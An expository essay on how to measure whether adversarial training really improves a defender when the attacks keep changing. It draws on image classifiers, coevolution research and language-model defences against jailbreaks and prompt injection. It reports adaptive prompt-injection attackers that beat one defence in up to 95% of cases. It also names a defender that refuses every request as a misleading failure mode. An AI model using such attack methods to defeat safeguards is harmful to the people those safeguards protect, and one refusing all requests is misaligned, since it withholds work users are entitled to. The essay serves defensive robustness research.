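# Measuring whether adversarial training keeps teaching a model as attacks change

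## What is measured when a defence trains against a changing attack

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers attack a model while it is still learning, with inputs or interventions chosen to make it fail, and train it on the results. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Bai, Luo and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the idea of training on such examples to game-theoretic papers of 2004 and 2005, and its first use on neural networks to 2014. Developers now apply it to language models as well, mainly against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply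 with a request it should refuse) and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read).

Adversarial training involves an attacker, which is the procedure or model that produces the attacks, and a defender, which is the model that trains to withstand them. In ordinary training the examples are fixed, so a falling error means the model has got better at them. In adversarial training the attacks change as the defender does, so the defender's error may fall because the defender has become stronger, or because the attacker has become weaker or stopped searching for new attacks. The error may also stay flat while both improve, which coevolution researchers call the Red Queen effect.

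### The worst attack in an allowed set

A loss is a number for how badly a model does on one example. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer: 99% confidence in the right label costs 0.01, and 1% confidence costs 4.6. Ordinary training looks for weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a minimum over a maximum:

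$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, x is an example, y is its correct label, D is the distribution that the examples come from, and δ is a change to the example. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance those that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. For each example, the inner step finds the allowed change that increases the model's loss the most. The outer step chooses the weights that keep the average of those losses low.

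If anyone could compute the inner maximum exactly, most of the measurement problem would go away. A value near zero would mean that no allowed change fools the model. But a neural network's loss has many local maxima as its input varies, and every practical attack searches incompletely for the highest one. Developers therefore record a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so the error always makes the model look more robust than it is.

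The size of that error depends on the search. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. They then tested it against different attacks, keeping the weights, pictures and permitted changes the same. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Under projected gradient descent, which repeats smaller steps and brings the result back within the permitted changes after each one, accuracy was 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

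We can represent the search as an attack operator, a procedure that takes the current model and an example and returns an attacked version of the example within stated limits. $A_i(\theta, x)$ denotes the i-th operator in a family, where $\theta$ is the model's current weights and $x$ is the example. The family might include a one-step gradient attack, a twenty-step one, a trained attacker model and a team of paid people. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) uses similar notation, with the model's current weights as one of the inputs to the attack.

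Operators for text look different from those for pictures but fit the same definition. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model against prompt injection by attacking its latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at every step. In each round of an attack, a second language model proposes eight injections for a training example, and the defender responds to all of them. A third model scores how far each response went along with the injected instruction, and the best injection goes into the next round. Thirty rounds make 240 attempts per example. The paper limits the attacker to writing in the part of the input that the defender has been told not to trust.

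With an operator in hand, one step of adversarial training on m examples is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\theta,\, A(\theta_k, x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_k}$$

where η sets the size of the step. The weights come in twice, once in the loss and once in the attack. Trainers commonly differentiate only through the loss and treat the attacked example as a constant, as Dreossi and colleagues explain for the one-step method. So each update is an ordinary training step, on a data set that exists for that step alone. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, call the distribution behind it the induced distribution at step k. Change the model and the distribution changes too. When the attacker is itself a model in training, the distribution depends on the attacker's history as well as on the defender's current weights.

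Tian and Mao measured how much the learning problem changes during adversarial training. They ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints, and used each checkpoint to attack both the training and test pictures. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network on the attacked training pictures, without attacking them further, and tested it on the attacked test pictures. The new networks' test error rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% for the 120th. The original pictures and the limits on the attack were the same throughout, but the later checkpoints turned the pictures into a harder learning problem. Loss values from the beginning and end of such a run are therefore not directly comparable, because they are measured on different problems.

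### Average loss, spread of losses and success rate

The mean loss on the current attacks is the easiest measure to record, but it can fall a long way without the defence improving. In the experiments in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender's training loss fell from about 0.62 to between 0.02 and 0.06, while the attacker's success rate held steady or rose.

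The mean loss doesn't show how losses are spread across examples. Suppose a defender has a loss of 0.50 on every one of a hundred attacked examples. It gives the right answer a probability of about 61% each time, and so gets all hundred right. A second defender has a loss of 0.01 on ninety examples and 4.9 on the other ten. Its mean is also about 0.50, but it gets a tenth of the examples wrong. Recording the per-attack loss distribution, which is the spread of the defender's losses across examples for each attack operator, reveals this difference. The operators are kept separate because a pooled distribution can improve when an easy attack becomes a larger share of the mix, even if the defender has not improved on any attack.

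There is some evidence from real training runs that the spread of losses across training examples is informative. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) compares image classifiers trained against a weak attack with others that trained against a strong one and overfitted, doing much better on training images than on new ones. Under the weak attack, most training examples had small losses. In the overfitted runs, the losses were more spread out, with a considerable share of examples at both the low and high ends.

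For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share either of attacks or of attacked cases in which the defender fails. These two shares can differ greatly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that published rates generally count goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. In one comparison the paper criticizes, one jailbreak method had 392 sampled responses per prompt and its rival had one. Because the numbers of attempts differ so much, the reported rates of 0.89 and 0.31 give very little evidence about which method is better.

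Somebody or something also has to decide whether an attack succeeded, and this judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions, the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. They have comparisons between products in mind, but two checkpoints of one defender could differ in the same way, say because the later one words its refusals differently.

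Few studies check how inaccurate their judge is, but Chen and colleagues did. In their test, a chosen word is supposed to appear in the response only if the injection worked, and the standard rule looks for that string of letters. They read 1,024 responses by hand and found that the rule had counted 67 failed injections as successes, often because the word sat inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". A stricter rule, which required nine verdicts from three judge models to agree, made no errors on the same responses.

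A falling attack success rate is informative only if the requests, the number of attempts and the judge have stayed the same. Even then, it measures the success of only one attacker, and that attacker has usually been changing too.

### Two attackers and two defenders

The obvious repair is to save both sides as training goes on and let them meet again out of order. A cross-play table holds the results for every saved attacker against every saved defender. The smallest useful one has four cells. Say that attacker 1 and defender 1 come from early in a run, attacker 2 and defender 2 from late in it, and that the defender's mean loss was 0.50 on both occasions. The training log is a flat line. These three histories, with invented numbers, all fit it:

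| History | Attacker 1 v. defender 1 | Attacker 2 v. defender 2 | Attacker 1 v. defender 2 | Attacker 2 v. defender 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides improved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Neither side changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The defender forgot the old attack | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If both sides improved, the late defender easily resists the early attacks, and the late attacks would have overwhelmed the early defender. If the defender forgot, the late attacker has moved to a different kind of attack, and the defender has learned to resist it but lost its earlier skill. An attacker that returned to its earlier methods would now do very well, and the two sides could repeat this cycle for as long as training continued.

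The cell for attacker 2 against defender 1 is 0.80 both in the run that made progress and in the run that went in a circle. Only the cell for the old attacker against the new defender distinguishes the two runs. It also shows whether there was a real change.

There is a piece of algebra behind this, from a field that at first sight has nothing to do with attacks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions alter the data that they later meet, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto the quiet road. They split the loss of a new model on its own data into its loss on the old data plus whatever the shift in the data adds or takes away. Doing well on the old data they call learning, and moving the data somewhere easier they call steering. (The loss of one model on the data that another brings about already had a name, "decoupled performative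 risk", in the earlier *Performative Prediction* (2020).) Applied to the four cells, with L(i, j) for attacker i against defender j, the change along the training log is

$$L(2,2)-L(1,1) = \underbrace{L(1,2)-L(1,1)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{L(2,2)-L(1,2)}_{\text{change of attack}}$$

The terms are −0.30 and +0.30 when both sides improved, and +0.30 and −0.30 when the defender forgot. The log contains only their sum, which is zero in both cases.

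The same split applies to a falling loss. Suppose the logged loss falls from 0.50, with attacker 1 against defender 1, to 0.30, with attacker 2 against defender 2. If attacker 1 still causes a loss of 0.50 against defender 2, and attacker 2 causes only 0.30 against defender 1, the attack has weakened and the defence has not changed. If those two losses are swapped, the defence has improved and the attack has not changed.

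Researchers who train game-playing agents have used tables like this for years, with a slightly different aim. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), pairs of agents learn together in separate runs of the same training, and each agent then plays with partners from the other runs. In one small game with almost nothing hidden from the players, the average reward was 34.2% lower with partners from other runs (the off-diagonal cells) than with partners from the same run (the diagonal cells), because the agents had fitted themselves to one partner's habits. Averaging the off-diagonal cells would be a mistake for an attacker and a defender, because in the table above that average is 0.50 whether both sides improved or neither changed.

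### Breaking a defender that stands still

A cross-play table covers only saved attackers, and the next attacker may do more damage. A best-response test checks this directly by freezing the defender, training or running an attacker against it alone, and measuring how badly the attacker can make it fail.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports both kinds of test on Go-playing programs. The researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat the current victim and training the victim to withstand the latest adversary, then played every adversary against every victim. Each adversary could typically beat the victim it had trained against, especially when the victim used little computation per move. After the last round of victim training, the researchers trained a new adversary against the final victim, and it also learned to beat its victim.

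A best-response test can prove that a weakness exists, but if the attacker fails, it shows only that this method found none with the effort spent. For games too large to solve exactly, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses that effort as the measure, and proposes judging an agent by how difficult it is to learn to exploit it, for instance by how much training the exploiter needs. Anyone who reports a best-response test should also report the attacker's budget.

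For prompt injection, a defence's failure rate can be much higher against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It failed in 1.8% of cases against a fixed set of injection templates, but in 89.1% and 84.6% against two search methods that refine their injections over as many as 800 attempts per case. An attacker they trained by reinforcement learning against that model succeeded in 95.1% of cases, with ten attempts per case. Their own defence failed in 1.4% of cases on the fixed templates, so a test on those templates alone would have shown almost no difference between the two defences. On the three adaptive attacks, it failed in 12.3%, 12.2% and 7.0% of cases. All three were held-out attacks, which the developers use only for testing and not for training.

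### Where the learning signal comes from

One reason an attacker might weaken during training is that its learning signal runs out. The learning signal is the part of the training objective that still gives the attacker or the defender a useful update, and the defender's can run out too.

A defender trained with cross-entropy loss learns most from examples it gets badly wrong and almost nothing from those it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct answer has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is p − 1. The magnitude of this gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

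Training on preferences behaves similarly, with the defender learning to favour a good response over a bad one to the same attack. In the losses that Chen and colleagues compare, each example's gradient is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the defender's margin in favour of the good response grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.02 at a margin of four. A defender with a loss close to zero has therefore nearly stopped learning from its current attacks, and whether it has more to learn depends on the attack operator.

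Attackers that are language models often learn by a different rule, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned higher rewards. One widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes a group of attempts at the same task and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and the model is not updated.

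Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out exactly for rewards of 0 or 1. With k successes among G attempts, the update equals the contrast between the successful and the failed attempts multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For sixteen attempts, this factor is 0.5 when eight succeed, 0.24 when one succeeds and zero when none succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ attempts in a group succeed or all fail, making the group useless, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

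Sixteen is a realistic group size. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes sixteen attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours before every update. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that all sixteen fail is $0.9^{16}$, or about 18%. At 1%, it is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. If every behaviour had a 10% success rate, the attacker could learn from around 78 of the 96 groups. At 1%, it could learn from around 14. Even in groups of 64, all the attacks would fail 53% of the time at the 1% rate.

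These figures may understate the share of useless groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that, because tasks differ in difficulty, the true share is at least as high as the formula gives for the average success rate. Suppose the average is 10%, but the success rate is zero for half the behaviours and 20% for the other half. About 51% of groups of sixteen would then contain no success, compared with the 18% the formula gives. Bay and Yearick found similar waste in 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one model. Of these problems, 32% would give no update in groups of sixteen, and 11.2% would give none at any group size because the model had either always or never solved them.

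This makes a low success rate harder to interpret. As a defender gets stronger, its attacker receives fewer mixed groups, learns more slowly, and so puts less pressure on the defender, whose loss stays low. In the extreme case, called disengagement, one side wins almost always and neither side can learn from the outcomes what to improve. From then on, a low, flat loss could come from an excellent defence or from a mediocre one whose attacker stopped learning too early. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model that looks optimal on the data it brings about to someone in an echo chamber, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". The training data cannot distinguish the two defences, so somebody has to bring in an attack from outside.

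The two rules also fail under different conditions. When the defender loses every time, it learns most if it trains with cross-entropy loss, but an attacker that compares attempts within a group learns nothing. A defender trained by group comparison would also learn nothing.

### Rival explanations of a falling loss

A falling loss has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same run. Further measurements can test each one.

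- Has the defence become better? If so, old attackers should do worse against the new defender than they did against the old one, held-out attacks should do worse too, and an attacker that starts afresh should need more effort to get through.
- Has the attack become weaker? The new attacker's results against an old defender will show it. The share of groups with mixed outcomes is worth logging as well, since an attacker with nothing to learn from is likely to stagnate.
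- Have the attacks become more alike? This is attack narrowing, a fall in the variety of the attacks that an attacker produces, and a defender can do very well against a narrow set while remaining open to everything outside it. Mądry and colleagues saw networks overfit to the restricted examples that a one-step attack produces. It is not inevitable: in Tian and Mao's runs the changes to the pictures became smaller as training went on, but their directions spread out.
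- Does the defender refuse everything? A language model that turns down every request has an attack success rate of zero and no use. Classifiers have their own version. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving the same label to every picture. The training scheme in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) guards against this by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarding it for helpful answers to them. Without a score on harmless inputs at each checkpoint, a low loss on attacks is hard to interpret at all.
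- Has the defender memorised its training examples? Attacking examples that it has never seen, with the same operator, will tell. Tian and Mao cite a CIFAR-10 classifier whose error under attack was nearly zero on the training pictures and 44.19% on the test pictures. With ordinary training, a network that makes almost no errors on the training pictures gets only about 4% of the test pictures wrong.

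## How coevolution research compared generations of predators and prey

Researchers who used artificial evolution to produce programs had to measure progress against changing opponents long before anyone attacked an image classifier. An evolutionary algorithm gives each program in a population a score, called its fitness, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best scorers. Competitive coevolution uses two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, and scores each program by how it does against members of the other population. Researchers don't have to specify in advance what a good pursuer or evader does, but fitness no longer has a fixed scale because the opponents change too.

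### The Red Queen effect

The name "Red Queen" comes from biology. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen found that a group of species is about as likely to die out after a long history as after a short one (Miconi, 2007, *The Road to Everywhere*). He proposed that this happens because a species' enemies and competitors keep adapting too, which cancels its own gains. The species has to keep adapting to hold its position, just as the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* has to keep running to stay where she is.

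A species that only keeps pace with its predators or prey survives, and it may still be improving. The biologists Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that modern predators may catch modern prey no more often than Eocene predators caught Eocene prey, yet might massacre Eocene prey if the two could meet.

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated animals that chased or fled from one another. Artificial genes specified the small neural networks that steered them. The usual way to follow such a run is to plot fitness against generations, but this curve can fall even when the animals are improving. Suppose the pursuers catch half of the evaders at generation 100 and 40% at generation 200. The pursuers may have become worse, or they may have improved while the evaders improved even faster. In the second case, the pursuers from generation 200 might catch 90%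 of the evaders from generation 100.

### Tests against ancestors

Cliff and Miller's remedy was to bring the old opponents back. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the best pursuer and the best evader of every generation.
2. Let each saved animal compete against the saved opponents of earlier generations.
3. Enter the results in a table with a row for each generation of pursuers and a column for each generation of evaders, and draw it as a picture with one pixel per contest.
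4. Read the picture along a single row or column, so that one of the two animals stays the same.

A CIAO plot, short for "current individual against ancestral opponents", shows how individuals from each generation perform against opponents from earlier generations. Because it leaves out later opponents, the results for each population fill only a triangle of the table. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later filled in the whole square by also testing each champion against opponents from later generations, which they called a master tournament. The result is a cross-play table, which developers of language models now build from checkpoints.

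The diagonal of the table, where each champion meets its contemporary, is the ordinary fitness curve. Its cells cannot be compared with one another because both sides change at once, as in the training log of the four-cell example. Bader-Natal and Pollack state in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (2004) that one side has to stay constant. Even then, a single opponent is not enough, and a whole row is needed, because a pursuer that has become faster at catching evader 100 may have become slower at catching evader 50.

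If both sides improved steadily, every champion would beat all earlier opponents and lose to all later ones, and the picture would divide cleanly along the diagonal, but real pictures are much messier. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of jointed block creatures that competed for control of a cube. A full table for their 500 generations would have taken 250,000 contests, so they used roughly every tenth champion, which cut the number of contests to about a hundredth. Wherever a champion lost to an opponent that its ancestor had beaten, the population had lost an ability, either briefly or for good. In one run, most champions of one population after about generation 120 won and lost against much the same opponents. Miconi and Channon infer that these later generations were only refinements of one type of creature, which the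 fitness curve would not have shown.

CIAO plots can also mislead. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) found that they can be ambiguous in how they show cycles, and recommended using other displays alongside them.

### Champions and whole populations

A table of champions also depends on the rule for choosing them. Usually, every candidate competes against the previous generation's best opponent and the highest scorer becomes the new champion, but a different rule could pick a different individual. Bader-Natal and Pollack add that the best member of a population may be quite unlike the rest, so a table of champions can miss failures that affect nearly all the others.

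Their alternative uses all the members of each saved generation. Every pursuer competes against every evader, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the average goes into the table. Then they compare the newest generation with the oldest one in memory. In the notation of Bader-Natal and Pollack, slightly simplified, the performance of generation i is

$$\text{Perf}_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k} \operatorname{sign}\big(P(C_i, T_k) - P(C_o, T_k)\big)$$

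where $C_i$ is the newest generation of pursuers, $C_o$ the oldest one saved, $T_k$ one of the $|T|$ saved generations of evaders, and $P$ the average result between two generations. A value of 1 means that the newest pursuers do better than the oldest against every saved generation of evaders, and −1 means that they do worse against every one. In simple games where the experimenters could measure true quality directly, the measure followed it closely.

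Testing every generation of pursuers against every generation of evaders takes many contests. With 100 generations and 25 animals on each side, a table of champions requires 15,000 contests, including those that pick the champions, and a table of whole populations requires 6.25 million. Saving only every tenth generation reduces the number for whole populations to 62,500. The measure also records only the direction of each change, not its size. A zero can mean that nothing changed, or that the pursuers gained against half of the evaders and lost against the other half. The result also depends on how far back the memory goes.

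Averaging over a population of attackers can hide a broken defence, because the average barely changes if one attacker in a hundred gets through and the rest fail. It therefore makes sense to record the results of both the average attacker and the best one.

### Local, historical and global progress

Even a complete table leaves open what counts as getting better. Miconi argues that much of the confusion in the field came from using "progress" for three different things. All of them compare new individuals with their ancestors, but against different sets of opponents:

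- Local progress is improvement against the current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against all the opponents that have appeared so far in the run.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

Selection rewards only local progress. Rock-paper-scissors shows how little that can amount to. Imagine a population that plays rock, and in which each new generation adopts whatever beats the last. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the results are:

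| Generation | Plays | Against the previous generation | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the sequence rock, paper, scissors, rock, every generation beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first, so there is local progress at each step and no global progress. The third generation is a step back historically. Against rock and paper, the only opponents seen up to then, scissors wins once and loses once, whereas paper wins once and draws once. A test against the latest opponent alone would have missed that step back.

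To prevent such cycles, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed an archive called a "hall of fame", which keeps past champions as opponents that new candidates must also beat. Current opponents then include old ones, so local progress and historical progress become the same thing, but global progress isn't guaranteed. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. The robots that evolved with it were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to robots that had evolved without it. Miconi's explanation is that the archive becomes a nearly fixed test. As it grows, the newest opponent makes up less of the test, falling from a tenth with ten champions to a thousandth with a thousand.

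Another reason an archive cannot guarantee global progress is that selection counts only the opponents a run has already met. Suppose there are ten possible evaders, and a run has met four of them. The old pursuer catches three of those four and would catch all six of the others. A new pursuer catches all four but none of the others. Selection on the archive favors the new pursuer, so the champion can now catch four of the ten evaders instead of nine. Sevan Ficici proved that this can happen whenever the aim is the highest average score, even if the archive never discards an opponent, but that it cannot happen if the aim is a Nash equilibrium. In this setting, a Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can exploit, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The guarantee requires keeping every opponent and testing against all of them, which, as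 Miconi notes, soon becomes impractical.

Nobody can test against all possible opponents, so researchers must estimate global progress from a sample. Miconi and Channon took opponents from separate evolutionary runs, so the animals being tested had never met them and could not have adapted to them. These opponents serve the same purpose as held-out attacks.

### Disengagement and reduced virulence

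Cycling wastes effort, but both sides keep adapting. In disengagement, they stop. Cartlidge and Bullock explain in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003) that this happens when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All the winners then have the same score, and so do all the losers, so there is nothing to learn from, as with a group of attempts that all fail. An evolving population can also lose ground, because random mutations continue and gradually undo what it had achieved.

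Cartlidge and Bullock took their remedy from parasites. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and Cartlidge recounts that it at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had spread, because a virus that kills its host too quickly has less time to reach the next one. In most coevolutionary algorithms, by contrast, parasites (the population that poses the problems) get the most offspring by defeating as many hosts as possible. Cartlidge and Bullock changed the reward to

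$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where x is a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite in its generation, and λ is the virulence, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when x equals λ. At λ = 1 winning more is always better. At λ = 0.75 the ideal parasite wins three-quarters as often as the top scorer, and the top scorer's own reward drops to 0.89. At λ = 0.5 the top scorer gets nothing.

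The experimenters tested the idea on a simple task. Two populations, hosts and parasites, each had 25 strings of 100 bits, all initially zeros. Each string competed against five random opponents, and the string with more ones won each contest. The algorithm used only the contest results, but the experimenters could also measure a string's true quality by counting its ones. They gave parasites an advantage by setting the probability that a mutated bit became a one to 0.75, compared with 0.5 for hosts.

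With λ = 1, a typical run disengaged twice, at generations 150–175 and 250–500. During those periods the parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50, the levels that mutation alone produces. The parasites got worse while winning almost every contest. An attack success rate stuck at 100%, or at zero, can hide the same decline. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random seed and switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement did not occur. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged and both reached higher counts than either would have reached alone.

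Cartlidge also tried giving the parasites a stronger advantage, with a probability of 0.9. At λ = 1, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Starting with λ = 0.75 prevented this, but switching to it after disengagement had no effect, because when all parasites win every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they get the same reward whatever the value of λ. An experimenter therefore has to notice the problem while some results are still mixed.

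Cartlidge and Bullock tested whether a more varied population would solve the problem. They used a second game, in which a host had to match a parasite's ones or its zeros, depending mostly on which the parasite had more of. In the standard set-up, the populations cycled between the two halves of the game and occasionally disengaged. Resource sharing, which rewards hosts for beating opponents that few others beat, split the hosts into two groups of specialists. Together they won about half of their contests, but each host almost always lost in the half it had not specialised in. With λ = 0.5 and no resource sharing, the hosts became generalists. Variety among attackers therefore needs to be monitored separately from variety in the results.

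Both games are toy problems, and the authors describe the runs as typical. Cartlidge also applied reduced virulence to sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order), and reports that it combats disengagement in complex domains as well as simple ones. But a less virulent parasite is a weaker test, and at low λ the two populations can remain evenly matched at a mediocre level. In 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust λ during a run. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud, 2011) later used machine learning to tune it continuously. The practical lesson for training a defender is to weaken the attacker when that keeps the results mixed, but to measure the defence against a full-strength attacker.

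### Four algorithms on predator and prey robots

Thirty years after Cliff and Miller, Nolfi and Pagliuca used most of these measures together in one comparison, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025). They simulated small wheeled robots in a walled arena three metres square. The predator tries to touch the prey as quickly as possible. The prey's score is the share of the episode it survives, and the predator's score is one minus that. The prey is a little faster, which keeps the contest balanced.

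Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four ways of choosing opponents. Archive draws ten opponents at random from a hall of fame. Maxsolve* limits the hall of fame to 25,000 robots and removes the weaker ones. Archive* adds variety by having ten separate populations contribute to one shared hall of fame. Generalist, which Simione and Nolfi (2019) developed, has no hall of fame. It maintains 80 robots on each side and trains copies of ten of them against ten opponents for 20 generations. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on this wider test. This filters out changes that help only against the training opponents.

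Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided every run into phases and played predators and prey from all phases against each other. To estimate global progress, they also took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey. The average scores were:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
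| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Archive*'s lead over Archive was also significant, but the difference between Maxsolve* and Archive was not.

All four methods made historical and global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so in every phase. The other three sometimes went backwards, and their final robots had uneven results against opponents from earlier generations. The final Archive and Maxsolve* robots did steadily better against older and older opponents only as far back as four phases before the end, while the final Generalist robots did so all the way back to the first generation.

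These scores are averages, and a predator with a high average can still have a serious weakness. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods. Another Generalist predator, which was generally effective, failed against a prey whose particular back-and-forth movement made it spin on the spot. In a tournament of 40 champions, the predator loses only one contest in forty this way, but an attacker free to choose its method would use that movement every time.

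## Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks

The robots in Nolfi and Pagliuca's simulations faced opponents that were also evolving, but in adversarial training on images, the attacker is usually a fixed procedure for changing pixels. This procedure can still weaken, because it follows the gradient of the defender's loss, and training changes the shape of that loss. In the best-documented case, the attack stops working within one epoch (one pass through the training images), which looks like a sudden improvement in the training log.

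### The multi-step attack and its random restarts

The one-step fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε, the largest amount the rules allow. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments below, ε is 8/255, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In projected gradient descent (PGD), each step has a smaller size α:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)$$

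where Π brings any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit.

Mądry and colleagues tested indirectly whether PGD finds the worst allowed change to a picture, because nobody can check this directly for a large network. For a handful of test pictures, they started the attack from 100,000 random points among the allowed changes and ran it from each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each picture lay in a narrow band without outliers, although the end points were about as far apart as random points would be. The runs had therefore found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher ones. When they trained on PGD attacks, the loss on the attacked pictures fell steadily, which they took as a sign that the classifier was becoming more robust.

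The restarts are good evidence that the attack doesn't get stuck because of an unlucky starting point. But all 100,000 runs follow the same rule, so a loss surface that makes one run fail could make them all fail, and the band would be just as narrow. Restarts can still help when the band is narrow. On a network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% under a single forty-step run and 90.4% with twenty restarts.

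### The collapse of one-step training

Each step of an attack requires a gradient computation, so training against a seven-step attack takes several times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one step could be enough. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 45% accuracy under a strong multi-step attack after six minutes of one-step training. Seven-step training with the same general speed-ups took 17 minutes to reach that accuracy.

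Small changes to the recipe ruined it, however. This table gives some of their results. The test attack had 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the test attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
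| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on unaltered pictures does not reveal it, since the two classifiers with no robustness were as accurate on those pictures as any of the others.

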